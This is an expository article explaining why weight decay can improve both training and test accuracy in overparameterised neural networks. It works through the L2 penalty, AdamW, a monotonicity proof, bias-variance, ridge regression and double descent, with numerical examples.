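# Why weight decay can raise both training and test accuracy in overparameterised networks

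## What are weight decay and overparameterisation?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the search for weights that make its outputs match a set of examples. With weight decay, the training algorithm also multiplies all the weights by a number slightly below one at every step, so a weight drifts towards zero unless the examples keep pushing it back. Statisticians used closely related penalties long before deep learning, in Tikhonov regularisation and ridge regression. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) recount in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* that people long understood weight decay in neural networks the same way, as a fixed penalty that narrows the range of functions a network can learn. Practitioners now use it in everything from image classifiers to large language models, and often credit it with keeping training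 stable.

An overparameterised network is one with enough weights to fit every training example. Usually, though not always, that means more weights than examples.

### The basic training terms

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights using only the training set, and the test set represents new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, define the generalisation gap as the difference between a model's probability of error on new data and its error rate on the training sample. A model has overfitted if its training error is low and its generalisation gap is large.

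For each image, the network outputs a probability for every class. Accuracy is the share of images on which the correct class gets the highest probability. Accuracy changes in jumps, so it has no useful slope for an algorithm to follow. Training therefore lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p over the images, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. An image with p = 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with p = 0.99 has a loss of 0.01.

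A network can have higher accuracy than another and also higher loss. Suppose two networks each classify ten examples into two possible classes. One gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 every time, so it has 100% accuracy and a loss of 0.67. The other gives the correct class 0.99 on nine examples and 0.4 on the tenth, so it has 90% accuracy and a loss of only 0.10. Weight decay can also affect loss and accuracy differently. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) found that it did not stop image networks from reaching zero training error but did keep their cross-entropy from approaching zero. Any statement that weight decay "improves the training fit" therefore needs to specify which measure improved.

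The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss L with respect to each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, w ← w − η∇L, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch. With batches of 128 images, one pass through the training set (an epoch) takes 391 steps. The gradient on a batch differs randomly from the gradient on the whole training set, and this difference is called gradient noise.

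Most training runs also change η according to a learning-rate schedule. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) compared three schedules over 100 epochs: a constant rate, a rate that drops at epochs 30, 60 and 80, and a rate that falls smoothly along a cosine curve.

Many networks contain normalisation layers. The most common kind, batch normalisation, subtracts the batch average from the signals entering the layer and divides the result by their standard deviation. As a result, multiplying the weights just before such a layer by any positive number leaves the network's output unchanged, a property called scale invariance.

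### The weight decay update

With weight decay, a step of gradient descent becomes

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L,

where λ sets the strength of the decay. Take η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, and a single weight that stands at 2 with a loss gradient of 0.3. The factor 1 − ηλ is 0.99995. Multiplying by it brings the weight down to 1.9999, and the gradient term takes off another 0.03, which leaves 1.9699.

The same step follows from a penalty on large weights. Add (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights. This is the L2 penalty. Its slope with respect to any one weight is λw, so ordinary gradient descent on the penalised loss gives

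w ← w − η(∇L + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L.

In the example the penalised gradient is 0.3 + 0.0005 × 2 = 0.301. Subtracting a tenth of that, 0.0301, from the weight of 2 again gives 1.9699. The algebra doesn't depend on which images produced the gradient, so the equivalence also holds for each batch in plain SGD. Loshchilov and Hutter prove this as their first proposition and call it a well-known fact.

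In that one step the decay moved the weight by 0.0001 and the gradient moved it by 0.03, three hundred times as far. The decay still matters because it always pulls the weight towards zero, while gradients from different batches partly cancel. If the gradients cancelled completely, the weight would lose about 2% of its size per epoch at batches of 128, and half of it in roughly 35 epochs. In a real run the shrinkage stops earlier, when the gradient balances the decay and ∇L = −λw. For a weight of 2 the remaining slope is −0.001, so the loss would still fall slightly if the weight grew.

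The same value of λ can mean different amounts of decay in different papers. Loshchilov and Hutter use λ for the fraction removed per step, without multiplying it by the learning rate, so the setting above would be 0.00005 in their notation. PyTorch, a widely used software library, multiplies the decay by the learning rate, so a schedule that divides η by ten also divides the decay per step by ten. The defaults in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw* are a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01, which together remove one part in 100,000 per step.

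### Why decay and penalty differ under Adam

*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) states that an L2 penalty and weight decay are equivalent only under unmodified SGD. Adding momentum breaks the equivalence because the optimiser then moves along a running average of recent gradients. If the penalty is part of the loss, its gradient λw enters that average and keeps acting in later steps, whereas decay applied directly to the weights acts only once.

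Adam, the optimiser behind most language models in one version or another, widens the difference. It keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average gradient, and v, the average squared gradient. Each step is then η·m/(√v + ε), with ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives every weight its own step size, so that weights with large gradients do not race ahead of the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets the two ways of adding weight decay side by side. In slightly simplified form, Adam with an L2 penalty makes the step

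w ← w − η(m + λw)/(√v + ε),

and AdamW, the variant that Loshchilov and Hutter proposed, makes the step

w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε) − ηλw.

The first formula divides the shrinkage term along with the rest of the update. (In the full algorithm, λw also enters both running averages, which complicates the effect further.) For example, suppose that at PyTorch's default settings two weights both equal 2, and their gradients have typical sizes of 1 and 0.1. AdamW shrinks each weight by 0.00002 per step. The L2 penalty shrinks the first by about 0.00002 and the second by about 0.0002, ten times as much, only because the second weight's gradients are smaller.

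Loshchilov and Hutter prove that no penalty coefficient makes an L2 penalty equivalent to weight decay when the optimiser rescales the gradients of different weights by different amounts. If the rescaling were fixed, with the gradient of weight i divided by a constant sᵢ, decay would be equivalent to a different penalty, (λ/2)Σsᵢwᵢ², which penalises weights with large typical gradients more heavily. But Adam's divisors change at every step, so in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) treat this equivalence as an approximation that explains only some of what they observed. Weight decay and an L2 penalty are the same procedure under plain gradient descent, but AdamW does not descend a fixed penalised loss, so theorems about penalties do not automatically apply to it.

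Loshchilov and Hutter report that replacing the L2 penalty in Adam with decoupled decay improved test error on image classification by a relative 15%. Decoupled decay also made η and λ easier to tune, because the best choice of each was largely independent of the other. With SGD and a conventional L2 penalty, the good combinations lay along a diagonal, so changing only one setting could make a good result worse. AdamW has since become the standard for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, typically with λ = 0.1.

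### Two definitions of overparameterisation

Under the simplest definition, a model is overparameterised if it has more parameters than training examples. This definition is enough for linear models. Fitting a linear model with d weights exactly to n examples means solving n equations in d unknowns. If d is at least n and no example's input vector is a linear combination of the others, the equations have a solution for any labels.

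Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, prove a similar result for a small two-layer network with 2n + d weights, where d is now the number of input values per example. The network can reproduce any labels on any n distinct examples. The first d weights reduce each example to a single number, with the weights chosen so that no two examples get the same number. With the examples ordered by this number, each of the n hidden units has a threshold just below one example and outputs zero for everything below that threshold. The first unit's output weight can be set to fit the first example. The second unit outputs zero on the first example, so its weight can be set to fit the second without affecting the first, and so on for the remaining examples.

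For CIFAR-10, this comes to a little over 100,000 weights. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on it had 1.2 to 1.7 million weights, or 24 to 35 per training image, and could fit even randomly assigned labels.

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them. The alternative definition is therefore based on the training error actually reached. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) defines the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches, on average, roughly zero training error. A network is overparameterised in this sense when its training set is smaller than that number. Fitting the training data exactly is called interpolation.

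Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, measured this quantity directly. They trained a network on a few examples, and if it classified all of them correctly, they started afresh with a larger random set, continuing until it failed. Before accepting a failure, they tried three more random starts. They also checked that each run had reached a minimum of the loss, so that they would not mistake incomplete training for a lack of capacity. The two definitions disagreed in both directions. Standard training often fitted far fewer examples than the network had parameters. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, could fit more correctly labelled images than they had parameters, but far fewer randomly labelled ones. Fully connected networks never fitted more correctly labelled images than they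 had parameters. The threshold therefore depends on the data, the architecture and the optimiser, and also on weight decay, which lowered the number of examples a convolutional network could fit.

In theory, the definitions can differ even more. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that a network can memorise N examples with a number of parameters that grows only as √N, up to logarithmic factors, provided that the examples are not too close together. However, each weight needs about √N bits of precision, so the stored information still grows in proportion to N. Sterkenburg and colleagues use a more extreme example, the family of curves sin(αx), to show how uninformative a parameter count may be. The family has only one parameter, α, yet there are arbitrarily large sets of points on which any yes-or-no labelling can be reproduced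 by a suitable choice of α.

Weights in real networks have limited precision, so a measured capacity is more useful for them. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a billion parameters could thus hold about 450 megabytes, far less than the text such models usually train on. Despite their size, large language models are generally not overparameterised in the sense of being able to fit every training example. D'Angelo and colleagues accordingly distinguish "over-training", with many passes through a limited dataset, from "under-training", with one or a few passes through a very large dataset. Weight decay may have different effects in the two settings.

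The definition by fit is more relevant to training accuracy than the definition by parameter count, because it concerns whether any training error is left to remove. Parameter count is a convenient substitute, and it is usually safe to use for image networks with dozens of weights per example.

### The puzzle

Weight decay sometimes improves both a network's fit to its training data and its test accuracy. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported in 2012 that it had lowered the training error of AlexNet, their influential image classifier, and Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2016 that it "sometimes even helps optimization". The better training fit is surprising because weight decay pulls the weights away from the best fit. Suppose that training has brought a network to weights w* at which the training loss is as low as it can go. The gradient there is zero, so the next full-gradient step takes w*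 to (1 − ηλ)w*, and the same would happen whenever training returned to w*. One would therefore expect weight decay to worsen the training fit slightly, perhaps while improving predictions on new data. An overparameterised network can fit every training example anyway, so it would seem to have nothing to gain from weight decay on the training set.

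## Why does classical theory expect weight decay to worsen the training fit?

The expectation follows from a short proof that applies to any penalty. Let L(w) be the training loss at weights w, and let R(w) be the penalty, which for weight decay is ½‖w‖². Suppose w₁ globally minimises L + λ₁R, and w₂ globally minimises L + λ₂R, where the decay strength λ₂ is larger than λ₁. Then the norm of w₂ is at most that of w₁, and the training loss at w₂ is at least as high as at w₁.

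### The monotonicity proof

At strength λ₁ no weights give a lower total than w₁, and that includes w₂:

L(w₁) + λ₁R(w₁) ≤ L(w₂) + λ₁R(w₂).

At strength λ₂ no weights give a lower total than w₂, and that includes w₁:

L(w₂) + λ₂R(w₂) ≤ L(w₁) + λ₂R(w₁).

Adding the two inequalities puts L(w₁) + L(w₂) on both sides, where it cancels. The rest rearranges to

(λ₂ − λ₁)(R(w₂) − R(w₁)) ≤ 0.

Since λ₂ − λ₁ is positive, R(w₂) ≤ R(w₁). The first inequality then gives

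L(w₂) − L(w₁) ≥ λ₁(R(w₁) − R(w₂)) ≥ 0.

So increasing the decay never makes the weights larger or the training loss lower. Venkatraman and Lakshmanan (2013) prove both steps this way in *Penalty Methods*, a set of course notes on optimisation. The result about the loss is obvious if λ₁ is zero, because w₁ then has the lowest possible training loss, but it needs the proof when both decay strengths are positive.

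The argument does not require the loss to have slopes or to be convex (shaped like a single bowl). It holds even for a model with only three possible settings. Setting A has a training loss of 0 and a penalty of 10, B has 0.3 and 4, and C has 1 and 1. At λ = 0.01 the totals (loss plus λ times penalty) are 0.10, 0.34 and 1.01, so A is best. At λ = 0.1 they are 1.0, 0.7 and 1.1, so B is best. At λ = 0.5 they are 5.0, 2.3 and 1.5, so C is best. The training loss of the best setting therefore climbs from 0 to 0.3 to 1 as λ rises. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, made the general point that multipliers such as λ are not limited to differentiable functions.

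The proof doesn't depend on the number of weights either, so it also covers a network with a thousand weights per training example, even though that network could fit every example perfectly. If the loss has a gradient, the result for such a network is slightly stronger. At w₂ the gradient of L equals −λ₂w₂, as in the balance between gradient and decay described earlier. Unless all the weights are zero, this gradient isn't zero, so some small change to the weights would lower the training loss, which means that any positive λ leaves the loss strictly above its minimum.

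The increase in training loss may be tiny, however. Suppose some weights w₀ fit the data with zero loss. Because w₂ minimise L + λ₂R, L(w₂) is at most λ₂R(w₀). With R(w) = ½‖w‖², λ₂ = 0.0005 and ‖w₀‖² = 100, the training loss rises by no more than 0.025.

Exact minimisation with a penalty can also be seen as finding the best fit inside a ball around zero. No weights with a norm at most that of w₂ have a lower training loss than w₂, because any that did would also have a lower penalised total. Raising λ shrinks the ball or leaves it unchanged, which adds no new weights to choose from, so the best fit inside it can't improve.

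### Statistical bias and variance

The penalty, then, can only worsen the fit to the training data. The argument for using it concerns new data, and usually starts by splitting the squared error on a new example into three parts. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) set out this decomposition for neural network researchers in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*.

Suppose that the label of an example with input x is y = f\*(x) + ε. Here f\* is the true function and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². Training on a random sample D produces a prediction f_D(x), and a different sample would have produced a different one. Let f̄(x) be the average prediction over all the samples that one might have drawn. The error on a new example is then

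y − f_D(x) = ε + (f\*(x) − f̄(x)) + (f̄(x) − f_D(x)).

Now square both sides and average over the noise and the samples. Squaring produces cross terms, but they all average to zero: the new noise has mean zero and is independent of the training sample, and f̄(x) − f_D(x) averages to zero by the definition of f̄. This leaves

E[(y − f_D(x))²] = σ² + (f\*(x) − f̄(x))² + E[(f_D(x) − f̄(x))²].

The first term is noise that no method can predict. The second is the squared bias, the systematic misfit that would remain after averaging over many training samples. The third is the variance, which measures how much the prediction depends on the particular sample. (Work on optimisation uses the same two words for a different pair of quantities, which concern progress from the starting point and noise in the gradients.)

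Geman and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two extremes. A curve drawn through every data point has no bias at those points, but it copies the noise, so its variance there is the full σ². A function chosen without looking at the data has no variance, but it is probably far from the truth. An L2 penalty moves the fit from the first extreme towards the second. It adds bias by pulling predictions towards those of a network with all its weights at zero, and it reduces variance by making predictions respond less to the sample. Predictions on new data improve if variance falls by more than squared bias rises.

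### Ridge regression, one direction at a time

In linear regression, we can calculate all of this exactly. Ridge regression chooses the coefficients b that minimise ‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖², where X has one row of inputs per example. Halving this expression gives the penalised loss from the previous section, where L is half the sum of squared errors.

The singular value decomposition rotates the coordinates of the labels and of the coefficients so that X becomes diagonal. The regression then falls apart into separate problems with one coefficient each. In each direction there is a single observation z = sβ + ε, where β is the true coefficient and the singular value s measures how strongly the training inputs vary in that direction. The estimate b minimises

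(z − sb)² + λb².

Setting the derivative to zero gives b = sz/(s² + λ), and the fitted value is

sb = z · s²/(s² + λ).

With λ = 0 the fit reproduces z exactly, noise included. With a positive λ it reproduces only the fraction s²/(s² + λ). Where s² is much larger than λ, the penalty hardly matters. Where s² is much smaller, the penalty removes nearly the whole fit. (If there are more examples than coefficients, part of the label vector lies outside the reach of any b. That part adds the same amount to the training error at every λ.)

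Suppose a direction has s² = 1 and a true coefficient of 1, and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1. The observation z is then either 2 or 0. Without a penalty, the estimate equals z and is wrong by 1 in both cases. With λ = 1, the estimate is half of z, which is right when z = 2 and wrong by 1 when z = 0. With λ = 3, the estimate is a quarter of z, either 0.5 or 0, which is too low in both cases. The following table averages over the two cases. Its last column is the expected squared error in predicting a second observation from the same direction, with fresh noise.

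| λ | Fraction of z fitted | Squared bias | Variance | Squared coefficient error | Training error | Error on a fresh observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.625 | 1.125 | 1.625 |

The training error rises all the way down the table, as the monotonicity proof requires. The error on a fresh observation falls and then rises. It is lowest at λ = 1, where the variance has fallen by 0.75 and the squared bias has risen by only 0.25. More generally, the best λ for a direction is σ²/β², the noise variance divided by the squared true coefficient. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) likewise recommends a larger penalty for noisier measurements in Tikhonov's original setting, where the goal is to reconstruct an unknown quantity from indirect measurements.

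A small penalty can help on new data while barely worsening the training fit, though it cannot improve that fit. When λ is near zero, the variance falls in proportion to λ, while the squared bias and the expected training error grow only in proportion to λ². At λ = 0.01 in the example, the variance has dropped from 1 to 0.98, but the squared bias is only 0.0001 and the expected training error is only 0.0002.

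The gap between the last two columns shrinks from 2 to 1 to 0.5. *When Does More Regularization Imply Fewer Degrees of Freedom?* (Kaufman and Rosset, 2013) gives the general formula for ridge regression. For new labels at the same inputs, each direction contributes 2σ²s²/(s² + λ) to the gap in total squared error, and this contribution always falls as λ rises.

Kaufman and Rosset also show that some kinds of regularisation can widen the gap between training and test error. In their simplest counterexample, the data consist of two numbers: the first is random between −1 and 1, and the second is always 2. A flexible model may choose any point in a disc of radius 1 around the origin, while a restricted model may use only the horizontal line segment from −1 to 1 inside that disc. The restricted model copies the first number exactly. The flexible model chooses the point in the disc nearest the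 data, which lies mostly in the direction of the second number, so it only partly follows the random first number. The restricted model therefore has both a larger training error and a larger gap, 0.33 against 0.16. Kaufman and Rosset find similar cases for ridge regression with a fixed limit on the norm instead of a fixed λ, and call regularisation in such situations "inherently without merit". It is a theorem for all models that a larger penalty never improves the training loss when the minimisation is exact, but the benefit on new data depends on the model, the noise and the choice of λ.

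### From statistics to neural networks

*Ridge Regression* (Hoerl and Kennard, 1970) introduced the method to deal with inputs that nearly duplicate one another, which leave some directions in which the data barely vary. If s² = 0.01 in such a direction and the noise variance is 1, ordinary least squares estimates the coefficient with a variance of 100. For a true coefficient of 1, ridge regression with λ = 1 has an expected squared error of only 0.99, nearly all of it from bias. Hoerl and Kennard observed that the coefficients can move far from the least-squares solution in these directions without much increase in the squared error on the data.

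They proved that some positive λ always gives a smaller expected squared error in the coefficients than λ = 0. This is because, as in the worked example, the variance slopes downward at λ = 0 while the squared bias is flat. The theorem doesn't specify which λ to use, since that depends on the unknown true coefficients. It also assumes that the data determine every coefficient, so it covers only models with no more coefficients than observations.

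*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993) credits Geoffrey Hinton with finding, in 1987, that weight decay improves generalisation in neural networks, and it offers an explanation in terms of coding. Suppose the training labels are transmitted by sending the network's weights and then its remaining errors. If both follow Gaussian distributions of fixed width, the length of the message is, up to a constant, the weight decay objective, which is a sum of squared errors plus a multiple of the sum of squared weights. A better fit shortens the part of the message that encodes the errors, but it shortens the whole message only if the part that encodes the weights grows by less.

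Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, analysed a linear network that learns from examples labelled by a "teacher" network of the same form. One of the two benefits they found arises when there are fewer examples than weights, so that many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly and form a valley in the loss surface. Without decay, gradient descent doesn't change the weights' starting position along the valley. Any decay, however weak, shrinks the components of the weights that the examples don't determine. In the limit of very weak decay, training ends at the perfect fit with the smallest norm, which Krogh and Hertz report to be the best choice on average. The error on new data falls and the training error stays at zero in this limit, which is the closest classical theory comes to improving generalization without worsening the training fit.

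The second benefit arises when the teacher's outputs contain random errors. The best λ is again the noise variance divided by the squared true weight, regardless of how the inputs vary. Krogh and Hertz write that decay at this setting "to some extent prevents the network from fitting the noise". They could extend the argument to networks with hidden layers only in a small neighbourhood of a good solution, where the network is approximately linear.

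They also ran an experiment on NetTalk, a task in which a network learns to pronounce written English. They trained a network with about 8,400 weights on between 400 and 5,000 words for 300 epochs. A weight decay of 0.00008 clearly lowered the squared error on 1,000 other words and lowered the share of wrong sounds by a smaller proportion. They didn't report the training error, so the experiment supports the prediction that weight decay improves generalisation but doesn't test the prediction that it worsens the training fit.

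Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off in *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, from the same 1991 conference. They trained a linear classifier on 600 images of handwritten digits and tested it on another 600. Training error rose as they strengthened the decay, but test error fell from 12.7% with almost no decay to 6.3% at the best setting.

Their explanation uses a bound from statistical learning theory. With high probability, the error on new data is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the model's capacity, meaning the largest number of examples that the model could label in every possible way. Weight decay lowers the capacity term but raises the training error. To measure the reduction in capacity, Guyon and colleagues added up the shrinkage factors s²/(s² + λ) over all directions, so a direction that the penalty has almost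 removed adds almost nothing to the sum. At the best decay, the sum was a third of the number of weights. In a larger classifier that also used products of pairs of pixels, the sum was only 196 for 66,049 weights, and decay still lowered the test error from 3.3% to 1.5%. That classifier had 110 weights per training image, so the classical account was never confined to models with few parameters. It focused on the number of directions that the penalty leaves free.

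Geman and colleagues measured statistical bias and variance in neural networks by training the same network on many different samples. They treated the number of hidden units and the length of training as controls of the same kind as weight decay, which they didn't vary. In one experiment, they flipped each pixel in images of handwritten digits with a probability of 20% and trained networks on samples of 200 images. In a network with four hidden units, bias fell and variance rose as training went on. The total error on other images was lowest after about 100 steps, but the fit to the training images kept improving. Adding hidden units also lowered bias and generally raised variance.

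However, the variance dipped in the largest networks, which Geman and colleagues attributed to incomplete convergence and their own decision to stop training early. They concluded that networks flexible enough to learn hard tasks from scratch would need impractically large training sets. Double descent, in which test error falls again as a network grows beyond the size needed for a perfect fit, later complicated that picture. It doesn't affect the monotonicity proof, which concerns only the training loss.

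### What an apparent exception has to break

If weight decay improves the training fit, either at least one premise of the proof is false or the improvement is in a quantity the proof doesn't cover.

The most demanding premise is that the optimiser reaches the exact minimum. The proof does not require a convex loss surface, but the lowest point is harder to find on a surface with many valleys, and a real training run stops after a limited number of steps. For example, a single weight might start at 10, with a training loss of 0.005(w − 1)², a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.01. After 100 steps of gradient descent, the training loss is 0.33 without decay and 0.26 with it, because decay pulls the weight towards zero, which at this stage is also towards the minimum at w = 1. With enough steps the order reverses, as the loss without decay goes to zero while the weight with decay settles at 0.5,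 where the loss is 0.00125.

If training without weight decay ends with a loss ε above the lowest possible value, adding decay can lower the training loss by at most ε. Therefore, if decay improves the training loss on a fixed dataset, the run without decay had not reached that lowest value.

With cross-entropy, such a run never finishes. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its last-layer weights brings the loss closer to zero, but no finite weights reach it. Geman and colleagues had the same problem with squared error, because their network's outputs could approach −1 and 1 but not reach them. They set the targets to −0.9 and 0.9 so that finite weights could fit the data. The premise also fails for AdamW, which has no fixed penalised loss to minimise.

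The proof also applies to the loss L in the penalised objective, not to training accuracy, which ridge regression can raise even when solved exactly. For example, suppose two points at x = −1 have the label −1, and points at x = 1 and x = 20 have the label +1. Least squares fits a line wx + b to the labels, and the sign of the line classifies each point. The distant point tilts the line so that it crosses zero at x = 4.75 and misclassifies the point at x = 1, giving a training accuracy of 75%. A ridge penalty on both w and b with λ = 20 moves the crossing to x = 0.79 and raises accuracy to 100%. The sum of squared errors also rises, from 2.31 to 2.60, as the theorem predicts. A report that weight decay raised training accuracy is therefore compatible with the theorem, even if the optimiser worked perfectly, as long as the loss did not also improve.

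The penalty trades off against the training fit only if shrinking the weights also changes the function that the network computes. In ridge regression, halving the coefficients halves every prediction. Shrinking the scale-invariant weights before a normalisation layer leaves the function unchanged, so it doesn't increase the training loss.

Lastly, L must be the same function in both runs, an average over a fixed set of examples that training reuses. If training uses each example only once, as is common for language models, the loss on each new batch measures how well the model predicts data it has not yet trained on. Classical theory allows weight decay to lower this "training loss", because it is a loss on new data.

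## Does having more parameters than data remove the trade-off?

Double descent is a real effect in which test error rises as a model approaches the size needed to fit its training data perfectly, then falls as the model grows further. People often cite it as evidence that the classical trade-off applies only to small models, and that a network with far more weights than training examples escapes it. The theory behind double descent explains why fitting noisy data perfectly can do little harm. But it concerns error on new data, so it doesn't explain why weight decay can improve the fit to the training data.

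### The double descent curve

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named the pattern in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. In one experiment, they computed N random features of each of 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then fitted a linear layer to these features, which amounts to training only the second layer of a two-layer network. If several settings of the weights fitted the data equally well, they chose the one with the smallest norm.

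For small N, the test error followed the classical U-shaped curve. It peaked at N = 10,000, where the model had just enough features to fit every label but could not classify new digits. With more features, the test error fell below the bottom of the U. The training error reached zero at the peak and remained zero as N increased. The norm of the weights was also largest at the peak.

Belkin and colleagues found a similar curve for fully connected networks trained by SGD on 4,000 images of digits. Each image has ten target outputs, so the networks had 40,000 numbers to match, and they reached a perfect fit at about 40,000 weights, or 50 hidden units. Belkin and colleagues suggest that researchers had overlooked the peak partly because regularisation and early stopping flatten it. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention the criticism that, for several methods, the test error curve becomes a single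 U again if one measures capacity by an effective number of parameters, though this criticism doesn't cover deep networks.

### The limit of a vanishing penalty

Beyond the peak, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, so the test error depends on which one training finds. Take a single example with inputs 1 and 2 and label 5. Ridge regression minimises

(b₁ + 2b₂ − 5)² + λ(b₁² + b₂²),

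and the solution is b₁ = 5/(5 + λ) and b₂ = 10/(5 + λ). At λ = 1, the prediction is 4.17. At λ = 0.01 it is 4.99. As λ tends to zero, the coefficients approach 1 and 2, which fit the label exactly and have a squared norm of 5. The coefficients 5 and 0 also fit exactly, as do −1 and 3, but their squared norms are 25 and 10.

The same happens with any number of examples. The shrinkage disappears in the directions that the data determine, and the coefficients in all other directions stay at zero, so the limit is the exact fit with the smallest norm.

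Gradient descent can find this fit without any penalty. In the example, every step changes the coefficients by a multiple of (1, 2), so a run that starts at (0, 0) can only end at (1, 2). *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) proves this for linear regression in general, provided the coefficients start at zero and the learning rate is small enough. A run that starts at (2, −1) ends at (3, 1) instead, because the example doesn't constrain the direction perpendicular to (1, 2). The very weak decay that Krogh and Hertz analysed would remove the leftover (2, −1).

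The theory for linear models applies approximately to very wide neural networks whose weights barely move during training. Such a network is almost linear in the changes to its weights, so gradient descent finds approximately the smallest change that fits the data. Hastie and colleagues caution that ordinary networks also learn their own features, which this theory does not cover.

### Why variance falls again

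For linear regression with many examples and many weights, Hastie and colleagues derive the test error exactly. In their simplest model, the inputs are independent with variance 1, the true coefficients have squared norm r², and the noise in the labels has variance σ². Let γ be the number of weights per example. Without a penalty, the two parts of the error are

- for γ < 1, a squared bias of 0 and a variance of σ²γ/(1 − γ);
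- for γ > 1, a squared bias of r²(1 − 1/γ) and a variance of σ²/(γ − 1).

The following table uses r² = 5 and σ² = 1. The test error includes the noise in the new label, which adds 1.

| Weights per example | Squared bias | Variance | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 11.45 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 5.61 |

When a model has about as many weights as training examples, the inputs hardly vary in some directions, but the model still has to fit the labels almost exactly there. The coefficients then vary greatly from sample to sample, and Hoerl and Kennard introduced ridge regression to address this problem. With more weights, the smallest-norm fit can spread the noise over more coefficients. For instance, if there is one training example with p inputs that all equal 1, an error of 1 in its label changes each coefficient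 by 1/p. The squared norm of the change is also 1/p, so it falls from 1 with one input to 0.1 with ten.

The second descent is not very impressive in this model. Always predicting zero would give a test error of 6, and a model with 0.1 weights per example would give 1.11. Each additional weight comes with another true coefficient to learn, and n examples can determine at most n directions. Large models do better if the additional inputs carry information about the same underlying quantities. Hastie and colleagues also study a model in which the labels depend on a few hidden variables and every input is a noisy measurement of them. More inputs average out the measurement noise, and the test error keeps falling as the model grows.

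Whether the smallest-norm fit predicts well therefore depends on the data. Belkin and colleagues prove an error bound that is lower for fits with a smaller norm, but they assume that the labels contain no noise and come from a function with a finite norm. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to treating a small norm as a form of simplicity that automatically makes good predictions more likely. The classical theorems concern the capacity of a whole class of models, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of an individual model.

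### Bias and variance in real networks

Geman and colleagues had seen variance dip in their largest networks and attributed this to incomplete convergence. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) also found that variance fell at large widths, this time in modern fully connected networks. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, then traced the full variance curve by training ResNet34, a standard image network with 34 layers, on CIFAR-10 at widths from one-eighth to four times the usual width. To measure variance, they split the training images into two halves of 25,000, trained a network on each half and compared the predictions, repeating this for three random splits at each width.

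The bias fell steadily as the networks grew wider, while the variance rose and then fell. The bias was much larger than the variance, so the total error fell throughout, with no double descent. When Yang and colleagues replaced some training labels with random ones, the variance grew enough to produce a peak in the total error.

Their main experiment used a weight decay of 0.0005, so it doesn't show by itself that variance would fall without a penalty. They report the same shape at other decay strengths, and they suspect that regularisation brings the variance down in large models. For a simplified linear network with a weak ridge penalty and abundant data, they calculate that variance peaks when the number of hidden units is about half the number of inputs. That is far fewer hidden units than training examples, so variance need not peak at the size where a model can first fit all its training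 data.

### What a tuned penalty adds

In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) asked whether the peak remains at the best λ. For independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance, they proved that the best λ is dσ²/‖β‖², where d is the number of weights and β is the vector of true coefficients. This matches the rule for a single direction, σ² divided by the squared true coefficient, because the average squared coefficient is ‖β‖²/d. With 500 weights, σ = 0.5 and ‖β‖ = 1, the best λ is 125 for any number of examples.

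At this λ, more data never increases the expected test error. Each direction with singular value s contributes σ²/(s² + λ), and another example can only increase the singular values or leave them unchanged. The λ in the denominator keeps a tiny s² from producing an enormous error. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a similar result for model size, using models whose input is a random projection of a longer input.

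They also tested convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, training each for a million steps. With little or no weight decay, the test error had a double descent peak. With the best decay for each width, the error fell almost steadily as the networks grew. Strong decay made training unstable, so they selected the weights with the lowest training loss from the last 5,000 steps.

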